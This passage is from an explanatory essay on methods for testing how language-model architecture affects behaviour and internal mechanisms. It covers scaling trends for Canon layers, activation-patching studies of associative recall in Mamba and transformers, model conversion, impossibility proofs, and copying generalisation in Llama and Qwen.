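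It is also unclear why the gain became visible. The later runs had at least ten times as many tokens and better data, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which mattered. Both studies measure performance, so neither shows that Canon layers change a model's internal structure.

### What a trend across sizes adds

An experiment at one size gives no indication of whether the effect grows or shrinks. Even two or three sizes help with this, and Allen-Zhu's runs show how different the trends can be. The table gives the gain from Canon layers in the average score on 13 benchmarks, with 1 trillion training tokens:

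| Design | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| GLA | +2.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Mamba2 | 0.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

For transformers, the gain shows no clear trend, and the saving in tokens, measured on MMLU, stays between 25% and 32%. For GLA, the gain falls steadily, and the token saving falls from 62% to 24%. A researcher who tested GLA only at 1.3 billion parameters would have greatly overestimated the benefit at 8 billion.

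Extrapolating further requires a formula, and three data points are not enough to determine one. If GLA's gain from Canon layers falls by a constant amount each time the model doubles in size, it reaches zero at about 10 billion parameters and becomes a loss of 2.6 points at 70 billion. If it falls by a constant percentage instead, a gain of 0.04 points remains at 70 billion. The second curve fits the data better, but differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise.

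Every model in the table trained on about 1 trillion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter also fell as size increased, from about 770 to 125. The gain may have shrunk because the models were larger or because they trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Telling these apart would require training one of the smaller models on 125 tokens per parameter.

Benefits also faded in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text. *IsoPLM* (2026) trained a family of these models at three scales, with the same data and recipe, to isolate the effects of mixture-of-experts layers and hybrid designs. The apparent benefits of both shrank as the models grew, though hybrids still generalised best across all the runs.

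A trend can also support a claim that two designs perform equally well. *GQLA* (2026) compared multi-head latent attention with a version in which groups of query heads share keys and values. With eight query heads per group, this version had similar training loss to the original at six model sizes, with data, token budget, optimizer and learning-rate schedule matched at each size. This is much better evidence than a tie at one size, where noise might have hidden a difference. But the comparison did not measure internal structure.

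A trend measured under one training recipe may not hold under another. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on artificial tasks. They gave most of the same tasks to five large language models, with three solved examples in each prompt and step-by-step reasoning switched off. The small transformers learned six of the 17 shared tasks, such as deciding whether a sequence contains more ones than zeros. At the longest length, the large models between them solved two tasks, only one of which the small transformers had learned. The small models had trained on each task and the large ones had not, so the comparison does not directly test the effect of size. It does show that the tasks a small transformer can learn are a poor guide to those a large model can do without task-specific training.

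### Finding out which mechanism each design learned

Small models are cheap enough that researchers can both retrain them and intervene on the trained networks. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) did this for seven architectures in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, training about 200 models per experiment. The study used less than 10,000 GPU-hours, which cost under $25,000.

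The main task was associative recall, the pair-matching task that Okpekpe and Orvieto also used. For example, given "A 2 C 3 F 9" and then the key C, the model should output C's value, 3. To find out how a model does this, Arora and colleagues replaced the original C with another key, which made the correct answer very unlikely. They then restored the original activations at a single token at the start of the second layer.

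If restoring the value token brings the answer back, the first layer must have recorded there which key came before it, and a later layer must use that record. This is induction. If only restoring the final query token brings it back, the first layer has already found the answer. The table shows the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest models:

| Architecture | Original text | Key replaced | Value token restored | Query token restored |
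|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The Based architecture, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, uses the same two-layer mechanism as the transformer. Mamba and DeltaNet seem to do the whole computation in one layer. The other three designs did much worse on the task.

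Mamba contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, much as a Canon layer does. Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions and with none. Mamba learned the task when the convolution covered at least one earlier token and failed otherwise. They then intervened inside the layers and found that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the token just after the value received information about the key through the first layer's convolution. So Mamba also first links the key to its value and then retrieves the value, but it does both within one layer. The first interventions did not reveal this because they treated each layer as a single unit.

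The convolution's effect on internal structure depends on the task. A second task used sequences from an artificial grammar, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. Without the convolution, Mamba could still learn this task, reaching 93.4%, and the interventions showed that it did so by two-layer induction, like a transformer. Ablating the convolution in an already trained Mamba could not have revealed this alternative.

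These results cover small models and synthetic data, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Allen-Zhu's experiments suggest that at least the convolution also matters on ordinary text. Removing it from a Mamba2 model with 1.3 billion parameters lowered performance to about the level of GLA without a convolution. This does not establish whether large Mamba models use the same mechanism, which similar interventions on released models could test.

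### Converting a trained model

A researcher can also change the architecture of an existing model and continue training it. For example, *GQA* (2023), which proposed grouped-query attention, averages the key and value matrices of the heads in each group to form one shared set. It then continues pretraining with the original recipe for a small fraction of the original number of steps. If that fraction were 5%, converting an 8-billion-parameter model that cost $100,000 to train would cost about $5,000.

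Turning a transformer into a recurrent model is a larger change, but it can take even less training. The usual method is distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs or activations. *Priming* (2026) describes two examples. Mamba in the Llama used about 20 billion tokens and kept a quarter of the attention layers. RADLADS, a later method, needed only 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the old model's pretraining data. By the rule of thumb, converting an 8-billion-parameter model would cost less than $3,000 with the first method and less than $100 with the second, including running the old model alongside the new one.

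The weakness of this method is that the old training history remains. Nearly all of the converted model's training took place under the old design, so the two comparisons differ:

- Conversion: Y(trained with a0, then with a1) − Y(trained with a0, then with a0 for equally long)
- Architecture claim: Y(trained with a1) − Y(trained with a0)

The converted model is compared with a control that receives the same extra training without the change in design. Heimersheim used such a control when removing layer normalisation from GPT-2.

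Suppose a transformer with 13 induction heads still has 13 after conversion. This is weak evidence about the new design, because the heads may be left over from the old one. If the number falls to 4 while the control stays at 13, the conversion caused the drop. Even then, a model that had the new design from the start might have ended up with a different number.

The outcome also depends on how the researcher initializes the new components. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) converted transformers into hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers. Copying the old weights left the new layers with badly adjusted memory, and much of the later training went into repairing them. With better initialization, the hybrids reached the same quality with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer tokens. If a researcher converts one model into two designs and trains them equally, any difference between them may reflect how well the starting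 weights suited each design.

The data used to convert a model can also change its behaviour. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) used ordinary web text and warns that this may weaken the instruction-following and alignment behaviour that the original model acquired in post-training. Researchers studying how architecture affects refusals, for example, could mistake this loss for an effect of the new architecture.

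Conversion is most informative when the model computes the same function immediately before and after the change. Qwen2.5 could be a good model for testing Venkatesh's claim about grouped-query attention. Giving every query head its own copy of the keys and values it now shares would convert the model to multi-head attention without changing its output. The copies could then develop separately during further training. If the circuits for name tracking or factual recall became less concentrated than in a control that still shared keys and values, sharing must have helped to keep them concentrated. If the circuits didn't change, training may have kept them only because they already worked well enough.

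### When a proof makes retraining unnecessary

Some claims about architecture can be proved without an experiment. If a proof shows that no choice of weights lets architecture a0 perform a task, no data, optimizer or length of training can make it succeed. The proof fills the whole row for a0 in the two-by-two table, including training recipes that nobody has tried.

Copying is a simple example. A recurrent model reads a text of n tokens and then has to reproduce it from its memory alone. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible texts, and each must leave the memory in a different state. A memory of b bits has at most 2ᵇ states, so:

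2ᵇ ≥ Vⁿ, which means b ≥ n·log₂V

A recurrent model with a fixed-size memory cannot copy arbitrarily long texts, however it is trained. A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

Such a limit may be too high to explain an actual failure. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* includes a Mamba2 model whose memory holds about 1.2 million 32-bit numbers. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the formula limits the model to copying texts of about 2.5 million tokens. The linear models that forgot a birth year after 500 tokens were far below any such limit, so their failure must have to do with what they learned.

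Proofs can also compare two types of attention. Altabaa and colleagues studied a family of retrieval tasks in which a number m sets the difficulty. One softmax attention head can solve them with a width proportional to m. If attention always spreads evenly over earlier tokens, the required width grows roughly as 2ᵐ/m for a fixed depth and numerical precision. For large m, a model with evenly spread attention and a reasonable width therefore can't solve the tasks, however it is trained.

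Proofs that a design can perform a task are much less useful for predicting what a trained model will do. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of transformers with experiments on 19 tasks. In one theory, transformers can compute only what a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰ can compute. This limit allows 17 of the tasks, but the small transformers learned only eight of those. It rules out the other two, assuming a standard conjecture about computation, and the transformers learned neither. Across the seven theories, predictions of failure were generally much more accurate than predictions of success.

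Predictions of failure can still be wrong if the theory describes something weaker than a real transformer. C-RASP is a simple programming language in which tokens can exchange information only by counting. A transformer can carry out any C-RASP program, but it may also succeed at tasks that no C-RASP program can perform. For example, C-RASP cannot express the basic operation of an induction head, yet small transformers learned it and could apply it to longer sequences. Before relying on an impossibility proof, one should check that it covers every model with the design in question.

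### Retrieval and copying after pretraining

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) uses theory to separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining. In its retrieval tasks, the model must give the token to the left or right of a given token, which may occur once or several times. In its copying tasks, the model must reproduce a sequence forwards or backwards, with or without repeated tokens. Transformers can represent a solution to all of these tasks. The theory concerns whether a transformer trained on short sequences learns a solution that also works on longer ones.

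They did this with a version of C-RASP that adds operations on position and can express simple induction. Earlier work had proved, for an idealised form of training, that transformers generalise to longer sequences if a program for the task exists in this language. The evidence that transformers fail when no such program exists is experimental. The predictions are the same for both directions, so retrieving to the left should be as easy as retrieving to the right.

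Released Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters lacked this symmetry and were consistently better at retrieving to the right and copying forwards. To find out why, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on sequences of up to 100 tokens and tested it on sequences of 101 to 200.

| Task, in either direction | Predicted to work on longer sequences | Result on longer sequences |
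|---|---|---|
| Find the neighbour of a token that occurs once | Yes | Perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a repeated token's first occurrence | Yes | Perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a repeated token's last occurrence | No | Less accurate |
| Copy a sequence without repeated tokens | Yes | Perfect |
| Copy a sequence with repeated tokens | No | Less accurate |

Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between left and right, so it probably came from pretraining and not from the architecture. Ablations support this explanation, since copying forwards relied on induction heads and copying backwards relied on mirror-image heads that were weaker before fine-tuning. The difficulty with repeated tokens remained after fine-tuning, as the theory predicted.

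The large models copied sequences of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly, even with repetitions, which suggested that they had overcome that difficulty. But when they copied meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, their mistakes began almost exclusively at tokens that had several different successors in the text, which is where the theory predicts errors.

The case for an architectural limit is still incomplete. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only one model, did not train a different architecture on the same tasks, and report accuracy only for runs whose training loss reached zero. Models trained on much longer sequences might not reach the limit at lengths that matter in practice. Fine-tuning the same model on sequences of up to 200, 400 and 800 tokens would show whether the errors always begin just beyond the training length or become rarer as that length grows.
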